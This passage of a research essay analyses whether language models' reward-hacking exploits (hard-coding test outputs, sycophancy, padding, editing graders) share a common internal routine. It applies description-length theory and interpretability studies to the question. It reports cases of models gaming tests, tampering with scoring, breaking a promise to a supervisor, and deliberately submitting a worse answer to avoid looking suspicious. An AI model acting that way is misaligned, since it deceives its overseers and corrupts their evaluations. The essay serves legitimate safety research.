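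Most of these neurons implemented narrow rules of thumb, or heuristics. One neuron in the smaller Llama model, for instance, was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of answers in that range. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each gave a small boost to 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems that type applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, which is consistent with several types contributing to each answer.

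The four operations shared some important neurons, but roughly 45% of those for each operation were important for that operation alone. The researchers also followed Pythia-6.9B through training, from the earliest point at which it did arithmetic well. The heuristics accumulated gradually and accounted for most of its accuracy at every stage. Unlike in grokking, the researchers found no earlier mechanism that the heuristics had replaced, and no general algorithm had replaced the heuristics by the end of training.

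*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) revises this picture for addition. It reports that three language models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a line for size with circles like those in modular addition. The models appear to combine the helices for *a* and *b* into one for *a* + *b*, then produce the answer from it. At some layers, a helix with nine parameters described the model's internal state better than a general statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

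The two accounts are partly compatible. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features contribute to addition, and the neurons they describe could be reading positions on a helix. The accounts differ on whether the whole process is one algorithm, which *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still treats as unresolved. Even if the helix account is right, it covers addition and does not show that one routine handles all four operations.

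Arithmetic rules should be relatively easy for a network to merge, because they are exact and the operations are closely related. Even so, small networks needed extra data to learn three basic operations together, and language models kept many of their neurons specific to one operation. Reward exploits are less closely related than addition and multiplication, so partial sharing is more likely than a single routine that replaces them all.

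## How can we tell whether a set of exploits is compressible?

A set of exploits is compressible if describing their shared structure once, plus what is specific to each, takes less information than describing every exploit separately. This depends on the number of exploits, how much information each still needs once the shared structure is described, and how much of that structure the model knew before reinforcement learning began. A network may still store a compressible set as separate tricks, so only experiments on the network can show whether it uses a shared routine.

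### Description length

*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) defines the Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols as the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that prints the string and then stops. A row of 10,000 ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it. The first 10,000 digits of π look random, but a short program prints them too. The results of 10,000 coin tosses can almost never be printed by a program much shorter than the results themselves, because fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits.

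No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. In practice, people estimate it by compressing the string with a program such as gzip and measuring the size of the result. The estimate can be far too high, since gzip finds no pattern in the order of the digits of π. Similarly, a failed search for common structure among exploits is weak evidence that there is none.

The choice of programming language also affects the result. Switching between two general-purpose languages changes it by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one into the other. This constant is negligible for a very long string, but a list of reward exploits might have only a dozen entries, and the constant could outweigh everything else. For a neural network, the architecture and earlier training play the role of the language, because they determine what is easy to express.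 *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) describes a model's architecture as an implicit prior that gives some hypotheses short codes and others long ones.

Minimum description length is a practical version of the same idea. As *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) explains, it adds the length of the encoded model to the length of the data when encoded with the model's help, and selects the model with the lowest total. Both lengths are necessary. In one experiment in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), a search that minimised only the size of the network produced a network with no hidden units or connections, while a search that minimised only the encoded length of the data produced a large network that had picked up accidental patterns.

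Two descriptions are comparable only if they reproduce the same behaviour. "Satisfy the evaluator" is a very short description of every exploit, but it leaves out which file to edit and which opinion to praise. It can be compared with a list of separate exploits only after those details are added and counted in its length.

### When sharing pays

Call the full description of exploit *i* on its own a patch, with length pᵢ. Let g be the length of the shared routine, and let rᵢ be the residual, which is what exploit *i* still needs once the routine is available. The set is compressible if

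g + Σrᵢ < Σpᵢ.

Programmers face the same choice when they decide whether to turn repeated code into a function. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson et al., 2022) presents Stitch, a tool that makes this choice automatically. Stitch looks for the function that most reduces the total size of the code, counting both the function itself and the programs rewritten to use it. In one of the paper's examples, three short programs each contain the expression 3 + a × b, with different values for a and b. The function that computes this expression corresponds to g, and the values that each program passes to it are the residuals.

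If every patch has the same length p and every residual the same length r, sharing is cheaper once the number of exploits exceeds g / (p − r). The following figures are invented, and the units are arbitrary. Suppose that each patch costs 100, the routine costs 600 and each residual costs 30. With eight exploits, sharing costs 840 and separate patches cost 800. With nine, sharing costs 870 and separate patches cost 900, so sharing wins. Other values move the threshold a long way:

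| Routine still to learn | Each patch | Each residual | Sharing is cheaper from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 5 | 7 exploits |
| 600 | 100 | 30 | 9 exploits |
| 600 | 100 | 95 | 121 exploits |
| 100 | 100 | 30 | 2 exploits |
| 100 | 40 | 30 | 11 exploits |

Sharing saves most when the residuals are zero, as in modular addition. If each residual is as large as the patch it replaces, sharing saves nothing, however many exploits there are. We must also count different exploits rather than tasks, because one patch covers every task with the same flaw.

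Real computer programs provide examples of both outcomes. *babble* (Cao, Kunkel and colleagues, 2022) starts with three programs that draw figures made of regular polygons and contain 208 elements in total. A single function that draws a polygon of any size and number of sides reduces this to 72, including the function itself. *Leroy* (Bellur, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2024) looked for shared functions in 122 short Python programs from a university course and found six, each usable in 2.5 places on average. The programs became slightly smaller, but counting the functions themselves, the collection grew by 1.2%, mainly because each function needed extra inputs and outputs to work in its new setting. Bellur and colleagues regard this collection as a worst case, since short test programs contain little repetition.

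A shared function can also be too general. A function that draws regular polygons can compute the turning angle at each corner, 2π/n, from the number of sides n, so the programmer supplies only n. A more general function that accepts any angle also needs the angle each time, so its residuals are larger. "Model the evaluator and satisfy it" could have this weakness, because it covers so many situations that each one might require long instructions.

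The general routine must therefore give a shorter description than narrower routines do, as well as a shorter one than separate patches. In another invented case, there are six coding exploits and six conversational ones. Separate patches have a total length of 1,200. One general routine, with the original figures of 600 for the routine and 30 for each exploit's residual, reduces the total to 960. But two specialised routines, one for automatic checks and one for human raters, might have a length of 200 each and leave residuals of only 15 per exploit, for a total of 580. All twelve exploits would then be compressible, but the shortest description would contain no general routine.

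Common structure can be hard to see. The expressions 2 + 1 and 1 + 3 both add 1 to something, but a program that compares symbols in order misses this unless it has a rule that addition works in either order. When Cao and colleagues removed some redundant steps from their polygon programs, the collection shrank from 208 elements to 196, but a method that compares only the written form could then compress it no further than 81, because the redundant steps had made the programs look more alike. Researchers had a similar problem with multiplication in grokked networks until they sorted the numbers by discrete logarithm.

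Finding the best shared part can be hard even when the structure is fully visible. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) simplifies the problem to flat lists of symbols, where a shared part only fixes the symbols in certain positions. Choosing the best single part is still NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. This is a worst-case result, and Stitch found good shared functions in collections of a few hundred programs within seconds or minutes. However, Stitch explicitly searches for functions that compress the collection, and training does not.

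### What pretraining has already supplied

A routine that takes an untrained network 600 units to learn could take a language model far fewer, because pretraining has already taught the model a good deal about graders. Only the units that training still has to add count, so if pretraining has supplied 500 of the 600, the routine takes 100. Sharing it, with a residual of 30 units for each exploit, then takes fewer units than learning the exploits separately, even when there are only two.

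Pretraining makes the patches smaller too, because a model that can already write code needs little instruction to return a fixed answer. If prior knowledge also shrinks each patch from 100 units to 40, the threshold goes back up to 11 exploits. If it shrinks each patch to 30 or less, sharing a routine never saves anything. Prior knowledge therefore favours the routine only if it shrinks the routine by a larger proportion than it shrinks the difference in size between patch and residual.

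Reinforcement learning can work by adding very little information to a model. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used it to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7 billion weights, on mathematical word problems. Training could adjust only 13 numbers, totaling 26 bytes (208 bits), which a fixed procedure then spread across the model's weights. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. It reached 83% when the model learned by imitating worked solutions, also with 13 adjustable numbers.

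Morris and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only its style had to change, for instance towards longer answers. They also point out that rewards carry little information. With a pass-or-fail grader, four attempts at a problem provide at most four bits. Such a signal seems unlikely to build a complicated routine quickly unless most of the routine already existed.

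The result may be weaker in other settings. All the tasks were mathematical, Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining, and Llama models needed roughly ten times as many adjustable numbers for the same performance. The experiments also didn't involve exploits. Training might be able to bring out a general exploit routine by adjusting equally few numbers, but if it could do the same for each separate trick, this wouldn't give the general routine an advantage.

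*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for distinguishing between bringing out an ability that a model already has and teaching it a new one. If a model knows 1,024 possible rules for a task, choosing among them takes 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and a single example can settle the choice if only one rule fits it. A model that lacks the right rule has to learn it, which may take far more bits.

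Donoway and colleagues measure learning as the model goes through a set of training examples. Before each update, they record the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer and take −log₂ of it to get a code length in bits. A correct answer with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit. After the last example, they add up these code lengths and subtract the number of bits the fully trained model would need to encode the same number of new examples. The remainder, called the excess description length, estimates how much generalisable information training has put into the model. It should be close to zero for random answers, because memorising them doesn't help with new examples.

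Researchers could use this quantity to estimate how much two exploits share. They would first measure how many bits a model needs to learn sycophancy from examples, then train a fresh copy on special-casing and measure how many bits that copy needs to learn sycophancy. If the number fell from, say, 400 to 150, training on special-casing would have supplied 250 of the bits that sycophancy requires.

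Donoway and colleagues warn that models learn the format of an answer quickly, which can look like learning a skill. Learning the first exploit might reduce the bits needed to learn the second only because their examples have the same layout. The experiment would therefore need a comparison copy of the model that had first trained on honest solutions to the same coding problems. The measurement also depends on the training method and, to some extent, on the order of the examples. The theory covers learning from labelled answers, so a saving there would not necessarily carry over to learning from rewards.

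How often an exploit works also matters, although the inequality doesn't include it. Donoway and colleagues calculate that a rule that saves one bit on each of the 1% of examples it applies to improves average performance by only 0.01 bits. An exploit that works on very few training tasks would likewise add little to the pressure for a shared routine, even if its patch were long.

### Short, small and easy to learn

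Training does not minimise description length. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) explains that gradient descent can't minimise it directly, because description length doesn't vary smoothly with the weights. Developers can penalise large weights instead, but small weights aren't necessarily simple. Abudy and colleagues write each weight as a fraction, so 0.1 is 1/10, while the smaller weight 0.02234 is 1117/50,000 and takes more bits to encode. For this reason, *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) describes the usual weight penalties as poor substitutes for description length.

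Abudy and colleagues tested whether the difference matters by starting with small networks that already solved a task perfectly, such as predicting the next symbol in a string of matched parentheses, and continuing the search for better networks under different penalties. They searched with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the networks with the best scores. The perfect network for parentheses took 113 bits to encode, and a penalty on description length kept it at that size. Under a penalty on squared weights, the search ended with a network of 1,140 bits, whose error on new strings was 10.7% above the theoretical minimum.

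The gap was much smaller when the search could change only the network's weights, not its structure. In that version, the penalty on squared weights led to 408 bits and an error 1.2% above the minimum. Gradient descent also moved away from the perfect solutions on the three tasks where the researchers could apply it. These networks are tiny compared with language models, but the results show that training can move from a short, correct solution to a longer and worse one.

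Ease of learning gives a third ranking. A general exploit routine could need a smaller weight norm than the separate tricks but take longer to learn, like the general rule in Varma and colleagues' account of grokking, so training might stop before the routine developed. Varma and colleagues add that when a task has few possible inputs, even training on all of them may not make the rule more efficient than memorising. Developers who use only a few graders might never create enough variety to make a general routine more efficient than separate tricks.

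Description length also ignores running time. A table of the first 10,000 digits of π is long, but a computer can look up any digit immediately, whereas the short program has to calculate the digits. Similarly, a model with a general exploit routine would store little, but on every task it would have to work out what the grader rewards and where the grader is weak. A model with a stored patch could recognise a familiar test file and act at once.

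A language model can do much of the extra computation by writing out longer reasoning. Morris and colleagues suggest that learning to write longer answers may require very few parameters, so this could be an easy way to save storage. The advantage would shrink if developers penalised long answers or cut them off. A model might also use general reasoning to discover an exploit and then, after enough rewards, learn to perform it without the reasoning. It would then store both the general reasoning routine and a patch specific to that exploit.

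### Four meanings of "common structure"

A common structure among exploits may mean that they share a label, a trigger, components or a single computation. These kinds of sharing differ in how much compression they could allow and in what evidence would support them.

Exploits have a common label if one description fits them all, such as "earns reward without doing the task". Researchers could test this by giving several people the description and checking whether they pick out the same transcripts. A common label doesn't help the network compress the exploits, because each one still needs its whole patch.

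A common trigger is an internal state that precedes several exploits without computing any of them. A representation of failure might be one, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically resorted to special-casing after honest attempts had failed. To test for a trigger, researchers could check whether inducing the state makes several exploits more frequent and suppressing it makes them rarer. If the state is only a trigger, neither change should affect how well the model performs each exploit when asked to. A common trigger allows only a little compression, because the network stores what starts the cheating once but still needs separate instructions for each exploit.

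Exploits share components if some of the same parts of the network help carry them out. For example, editing a test file and rigging a timer both require a model to read the grading code. If the same part of the network does this for both exploits, disabling it should impair both while leaving their other steps intact. Researchers would also have to check honest programming, which involves reading code too. If that suffered equally, the component would belong to coding in general, and researchers would learn little about exploits from it. Shared components can make a set of exploits much more compressible if they make up most of each patch, even if no single routine produces every exploit.

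A single shared computation would be a procedure that takes in information about a grader and produces whatever behaviour satisfies it, such as editing a file or giving a compliment. Showing that one exists would require evidence like that which Nanda and colleagues found for modular addition. Researchers would need to identify the procedure inside the network and show that removing it eliminates dissimilar exploits but leaves honest abilities intact. They could also change the model's internal representation of what the grader rewards from agreement to brevity. A flattering model should then switch to short replies, and the equivalent change in a coding task should make its programs shorter. A negative result would be less informative, because the network might represent the two graders in unrelated ways, as happened with the two artificial languages for addition.

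Transfer, in which training on one exploit makes another more likely, could result from a common trigger, shared components or a single shared computation. Researchers can narrow down the cause by measuring how often the model attempts exploits and, separately, how often those attempts succeed. A common trigger would make the model try to exploit more graders without making it more skilled at exploiting them, while a shared computation should also help it succeed against unfamiliar graders.

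## What does each exploit require the model to compute?

Special-casing, sycophancy, padding and grader manipulation end in very different actions, but they could share earlier steps, such as noticing what the grader checks. Padding and the simplest kinds of sycophancy don't need those steps, because a fixed habit gives the same result. How much a shared routine could save therefore depends on which exploits we count and how much detail the model can read from the prompt instead of storing.

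### The four exploits step by step

A fixed habit, such as "write a long answer", is a rule that connects a feature of the task to a feature of the response without representing the grader. In training, a habit can earn as much reward as a procedure that works out what the grader rewards, so the two look alike. They differ when the grader changes. If a prompt states that length no longer counts, a model that pads by habit will keep padding, while one that works out what the grader rewards will stop.

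In *RH-Detect*'s example of special-casing, a program should sort documents into clusters, and the grader runs it on known inputs. The model writes the expected cluster numbers into the code. To do this, it has to read the test inputs and expected outputs, predict that the grader will compare outputs on those inputs and few others, and write code that recognises them. A habit of copying expected outputs whenever they are visible and an honest attempt has failed would lead to the same code. However, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a set of tasks for measuring exploits by models that use tools, also counts code tailored to checks the model can only infer. Copying can't produce that code, because the model has no expected outputs to copy.

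Padding requires much less computation. The model only has to read the task and write more than it needs. It doesn't have to know anything about the grader, because training has already strengthened long answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how a reward model could learn to treat length as a sign of quality, because informative answers may be both longer and better. Optimising against that reward model would then produce longer answers that are no better. Alibaba's Qwen Team reports padding in web page code in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). When the graders judged pages from source code and screenshots, models learned to raise their scores by writing more and more styling and script code. Length stayed stable when the grader operated each page in a browser and scored how it behaved.

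In another *RH-Detect* example, the score for a recommendation letter depends partly on how often positive words appear, and the model adds superlatives instead of evidence. This exploit is similar to padding but can involve more reading. If the prompt states the scoring rule, a model can exploit it even if training never rewarded superlatives.

Some forms of sycophancy require only a simple habit, while others require the model to infer what the user believes. A model can flatter people by opening every reply with a compliment. To agree with an opinion the user has stated, it only has to repeat it. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that training on human preferences can strengthen agreement when the preference data favour responses that match the user's premise, so rewards could build this habit directly. If the user hasn't stated an opinion, the model has to guess it from clues such as their profession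 or choice of words.

To manipulate a grader, a model usually has to read the scoring code, find a value that determines the score, and make a change that lasts until scoring. o3's timer exploit required all three steps. Habitually editing whichever test fails requires less computation but often achieves nothing. *FrogNano* (2026), on training a small coding agent, describes submissions that change only test files and fix nothing as "usually ineffective". The grader in that work has hidden tests, so a model that understood it accurately would have little reason to submit such a change. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), models sometimes edited the test files and also produced a correct answer, so they probably gained nothing from the edit.

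| Exploit | What the model reads | What it must know about the grader | What it does | Would a fixed habit produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special-casing | Test inputs and expected outputs | Which inputs the grader runs | Returns the expected outputs for those inputs | Yes, if the tests are visible |
| Padding | The task | Nothing | Writes more | Yes |
| Praise | Almost nothing | Nothing | Compliments the user | Yes |
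| Agreement with a stated view | The user's opinion | Nothing more | Repeats the opinion | Yes |
| Agreement with an unstated view | Clues about the user | What this person probably believes | Argues for that belief | No |
| Editing a failing test | The test's result | That passing tests count | Weakens or removes the test | Yes, but it often fails |
| Targeted grader manipulation | Scoring code and access to files | Which value sets the score and whether a change will last | Changes that value | No, unless graders share the same flaw |

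The table lists the minimum computation each exploit requires. A capable model may do more, such as reasoning about its raters before padding an answer.

### Grounds for treating the exploits as different in kind

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward process from gaming a reward function. In its main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The agent could tamper with the reward function, for example by changing it to reward rocks. It could also tamper with the function's input by, in effect, taping a picture of a diamond to its camera lens. If the function gave some arrangement of the grid a higher reward than the designer intended, the agent could game it by producing that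 arrangement, without tampering with the function or its input.

By this standard, a model that replaces a `verify()` function with one that always passes has tampered with the reward function. When o3 falsified its running time, it tampered with the input, because the scoring function received a false time. Special-casing and padding are gaming, because the grader runs as written but gives a bad answer a good score.

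To tamper, a model needs some way to influence the reward process, such as permission to edit a file, whereas gaming only requires producing an output that scores too well. Everitt and colleagues say an agent might come to tamper through advanced causal reasoning or in some other way, so they don't claim that tampering requires sophisticated thought.

They also describe input tampering as a variety of gaming, so their categories overlap. Sycophancy could count as gaming or tampering. They mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to generate more likes, which they would count as tampering if the intended task is to serve useful content. By the same reasoning, a compliment would be gaming if it suits a rater's existing taste, and tampering with the reward function if it improves the rater's mood and so raises later ratings. The network might compute the same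 compliment in both cases.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, classify failures by why the measure and the goal come apart. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it. They describe four variants:

- **Regressional.** The measure M equals the goal G plus random error, so selecting for a high M also selects for lucky errors. If G and the error are independent and follow normal distributions with the same spread, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better than average.
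- **Extremal.** Selection pushes the measure to extreme values, where its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds.
- **Causal.** An action raises the measure without improving the goal, as when a teacher changes students' grades.
- **Adversarial.** Another agent, with different goals, responds to the measure. The standard example is a story from colonial India, where people supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

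The exploits don't match these variants one to one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treats padding as causal, but it could also be extremal if length correlates with quality only among answers of ordinary length. Grader manipulation resembles the teacher changing grades, and it is also adversarial when a model does it to increase its own reward. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that the variants often occur together. *EvalSafetyGap* adds that researchers cannot identify the variant from a symptom alone and need evidence of the mechanism behind it.

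The variants of Goodhart's law are only indirect evidence about what a model computes. A developer who generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score will get regressional errors even if the model has no information about the scoring.

*EvalSafetyGap* lists four mechanisms under reward hacking: exploiting a learned reward model, exploiting visible tests, manipulating the environment in which code runs, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. Neglect doesn't require the model to find an exploit, because the model may just put no effort into what earns no reward. This supports the survey's warning against a single rate, which could fall because models padded less even while more of them rewrote their graders. The warning concerns measurement and doesn't show that the mechanisms are separate inside a network. The survey also recommends reporting whether the behaviour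 persists after the loophole is closed, which would help identify habits.

### Sycophancy as several behaviours

Experiments on sycophancy provide more direct evidence of separate computations. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared agreement with a user's false claim, agreement with a true claim, and exaggerated praise. They used questions about arithmetic and simple facts (in one example, the user believes that 18 − 12 is 5), and kept only those that the model answered correctly when the prompt was neutral. For each behaviour, they averaged the model's internal activations separately over examples with and without it, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in the activation space.

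In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose moderately from layer 30. The praise direction's similarity to each of them stayed below 0.2 throughout. When the researchers added one of these directions to the model's activations as it produced its answers, the rate of the corresponding behaviour changed strongly, while the rates of the other two changed little. They found the same pattern in two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B.

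Vennemeyer and colleagues made their examples of praise by inserting compliments into responses, so the praise direction might partly reflect complimentary wording. Still, the steering results show that a model can praise more without agreeing more. They conclude that sycophancy isn't a single mechanism, but they leave open whether the behaviours also share structure that linear directions cannot capture.

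The answer may also depend on the model. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) distinguished giving in on facts from giving in on opinions. In each conversation, the assistant corrected a false claim or took a neutral position on an opinion before the user objected. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to recognise one kind of giving in, then tested it on the other kind, with a score of 0.5 equal to chance.

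| Model | Trained on facts: facts / opinions | Trained on opinions: opinions / facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.93 / 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 / 0.61 | 0.92 / 0.70 |

The directions for giving in on opinions and on facts had a similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. In Llama, the opinion direction could change the rate of giving in on opinions by 59 percentage points, while the fact direction could change it by only 19. Baez and colleagues balanced features such as topic and length but caution that other differences between their two sets of conversations may have affected the results.

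One network can therefore encode two behaviours together while another encodes them separately, so a list of exploits isn't enough to show how much they share. If giving in on facts and giving in on opinions can be mostly separate within one model, there is less reason to assume that flattery and rigging a timer come from the same computation.

### From copying values to reasoning about hidden tests

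Coding exploits also vary widely. *The Verification Horizon* describes seven shortcuts that Qwen-Turbo took while working on real changes to open-source software. The grader applied the model's changes and ran a set of tests. An automated review looked for each shortcut in the record of every run, and the team compared the pass rates of those runs. The average pass rate was 60.0%.

| Shortcut | What the model does | Share of runs | Pass rate |
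|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting visible tests | Tailors code to values, names or conditions in the tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tampering with tests | Weakens checks, skips them or changes expected outputs | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the test set-up | Changes settings such as time limits or which tests run | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Mining the project's history | Searches stored versions of the code for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
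| Looking up the fix | Searches outside sources for information about it | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution | Obtains or applies the actual fix | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Reasoning about the grader | Chooses changes according to how it expects the grader to work | 8.8% | 56.4% |

Fitting visible tests can be as simple as copying a sample value, but it can also take some analysis. In one example, the model was working on a date library and found that the tests set the default conversion factors and expected calendar arithmetic, so it planned a branch that would check whether the factors were the defaults. Reasoning about the grader requires guessing about something the model can't observe. In another run, the model considered whether to restore a test file that would then fail, and whether the grader had changed the tests or would run its own. Retrieving a solution requires hardly any knowledge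 of the grader, since a correct fix should pass almost any reasonable test.

The model tampered with the test set-up in 8.3% of runs, about twice as often as it retrieved a solution, even though tampering had the lowest pass rate of the seven behaviours. A model with an accurate picture of this grader should have avoided it. This is weak evidence that the model had a collection of habits rather than an accurate picture of the grader. Difficult tasks could both lower the pass rate and push the model towards shortcuts, and the Qwen Team had already removed some loopholes and cut off network access for many tasks. Some of the flagged behaviour may also be harmless. In one example of test tampering, the model created a new test file to reproduce a bug.

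### Shared steps and what remains

Exploits that end in different actions may begin with the same steps. A model could notice what the grader checks, find a difference between the check and the task, choose a way to use that difference, and carry it out. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* detects hard-coded answers and edited test files separately, but both exploits can begin with reading the same files. A model that has read the scoring code could choose between copying the expected values and changing the function that compares them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* lets a single run fall into several categories and uses a fixed rule to choose the main one.

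But honest work also involves noticing what the grader checks. Programmers read tests to find out what their code should do, and the study of escalation channels does not count reading test files as hacking. Similarly, the early signal that Vennemeyer and colleagues found appeared in both sycophantic and honest agreement, so it seems to be a signal of agreement in general.

Finding a difference between the check and the task is more specific to exploits, so it would be a better candidate for a shared step. In special-casing, the tests cover only some of the possible inputs, and in sycophancy, what the user wants to hear can differ from what is true. The later layers in Vennemeyer and colleagues' experiment did distinguish agreement with false claims from agreement with true ones. That might reflect a conflict between pleasing the user and being accurate, or just whether the claim was true.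 The experiment doesn't show that a model uses the same representation when it looks for weaknesses in a test suite.

The residual for each exploit only has to include information the network must store, because the model can read anything in the prompt or the files when it needs it. The residual is small for special-casing with visible tests. There may be thousands of expected outputs, but the model can copy them from the file, and it can already write the code. If the tests are hidden, the model has to infer the outputs or learn them through repeated rewards, and the residual could become as large as the full list of outputs.

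For grader manipulation, the residual is small to moderate when the model can read the scoring code, because the code includes the names of files and variables. Some details may be missing from the code, such as whether an edit will survive until scoring. If the model can't see the scoring code, it has to learn by trial and error which actions raise the score, and the residual may then include most of the exploit.

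Agreeing with a stated opinion leaves the model little to work out, since the opinion is in the prompt. An unstated opinion has to be inferred, although pretraining has taught the model a good deal about what different people tend to believe. The prompt usually doesn't show whether a rater responds best to praise, agreement or reassurance, so the model has to learn that from rewards or guess it from general knowledge of people.

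Padding's residual is the smallest of the four, but also the hardest to infer from a typical prompt. It is little more than the fact that the grader gives longer answers higher scores. A general routine would still need that fact, and a network that has learned it needs almost nothing else to pad. The residual is therefore about as large as a separate padding habit, so sharing a routine saves almost nothing. A model might guess from what it has read about raters that they like long answers, but that guess would be wrong for a grader like the Qwen Team's browser-based one, which scores how a page behaves.

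## Is “model the evaluator and satisfy it” a single computation?

"Model the evaluator and satisfy it" probably draws on several abilities, such as understanding code to predict a test suite's verdict and understanding people to predict a human rater's. Language models learn much of both in pretraining, so reinforcement learning might only have to connect these abilities to a single goal, getting a high score. Experiments that change a model's beliefs about its grader suggest that some models trained with automatic graders have such a connection, but they don't show that the same connection also produces flattery.

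### The routine in four steps

Written out, the routine has four steps:

1. Identify the grader.
2. Predict what it will score highly.
3. Search for the cheapest way to get a high score.
4. Act.

The prediction and the search amount to choosing the response *a* that maximises

S(a, e) − λC(a).

Here *e* is the evaluator, S(a, e) is the model's estimate of the score *e* will give response *a*, C(a) is the effort *a* takes, and λ is the weight on that effort. The routine is a single computation only if one mechanism can compute S for very different evaluators.

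| Step | Unit test | Human rater | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the grader | Find the test file | Notice who is reading, or recall that people rate such replies | Recall that a network scores such replies |
| Predict the score | Trace the code or run it | Guess what this person knows, believes and enjoys | Guess what raters liked, and what the network mistook for it |
| Search | Change the code and run the tests again | Compare possible replies in advance | Compare possible replies in advance |
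| Act | Edit files | Write the reply | Write the reply |

A single mechanism could plausibly identify all three graders, because a model that has read about AI training could reason about how developers usually score tasks like the one in its prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) quotes a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training that reasons this way. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. It considered admitting that it needed the tool, then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests and that the tests would fail, so it made the promise and then broke it.

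Predicting the score is the hardest step to share across evaluators. A model can predict a unit test's verdict by tracing or running the test's code. To predict a human rater's score, it has to rely on what it knows about people, and it usually can't try out a reply before sending it. Knowledge of people also helps predict a reward model's scores, but not its mistakes, such as a high score for a padded answer that a human rater would find tiresome.

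Different exploits can share the search step more easily. Once the model has expected scores, it can compare responses in the same way regardless of what produced the scores. But honest work needs this search too, as when a programmer tries three fixes and keeps the one that works. Acting mostly uses skills the model also needs for honest tasks, such as editing a file or writing a paragraph.

### What models write about their graders

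Some reasoning models write out these steps in their chain of thought, the text they produce before answering. Højmark and colleagues tested whether two checkpoints of o3, saved partway through training, pursue reward. The checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts and took final actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%. In at least 7% of transcripts, they therefore targeted the grader without having written about it. On some tests, they looked for the grader itself in up to a third of runs, for instance by opening a grading script.

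A few recorded cases seem to involve two graders at once. Højmark and colleagues cite one from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes a METR test in which OpenAI's o1-preview had to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. After several failed attempts, it made the program copy a finished model and add random noise to the weights to "simulate" fine-tuning. The Mythos case is clearer because the model weighed an automatic score against a person's likely reaction.

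Models also collect information about graders they can't see. According to Højmark and colleagues, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal details of a secret test suite. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's report on the attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked.

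These cases show that models can reason about graders, but most of the cases come from programming, and researchers often pick transcripts because they are striking. Written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to what caused an action. Højmark and colleagues note that it often doesn't correspond clearly to the model's final action.

A model that works out how to satisfy the grader in its written reasoning might not need a separate mechanism for doing so. It could combine what it knows about graders with the general reasoning it uses to plan a holiday or debug a program. Disabling that reasoning would stop many exploits but also damage honest problem-solving. The only part specific to exploits would be whatever directs the reasoning towards the grader, which is closer to a common trigger than to a shared computation.

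### How little training might have to add

A single routine looks most plausible if we count only what reinforcement learning has to add. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text that includes teachers' marks on essays, reviewers' comments on code, and the output of programs. It therefore starts reinforcement learning with a rough version of S for people and another for programs. It can already predict that a reader will enjoy a compliment or that a test will fail, but it may lack a link from such predictions to its choice of response.

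In the inequality that compares a shared routine with separate patches, the term for the routine would then be only the size of this link. Morris and colleagues made a model much better at mathematics by adjusting 13 numbers, so the link could be small.

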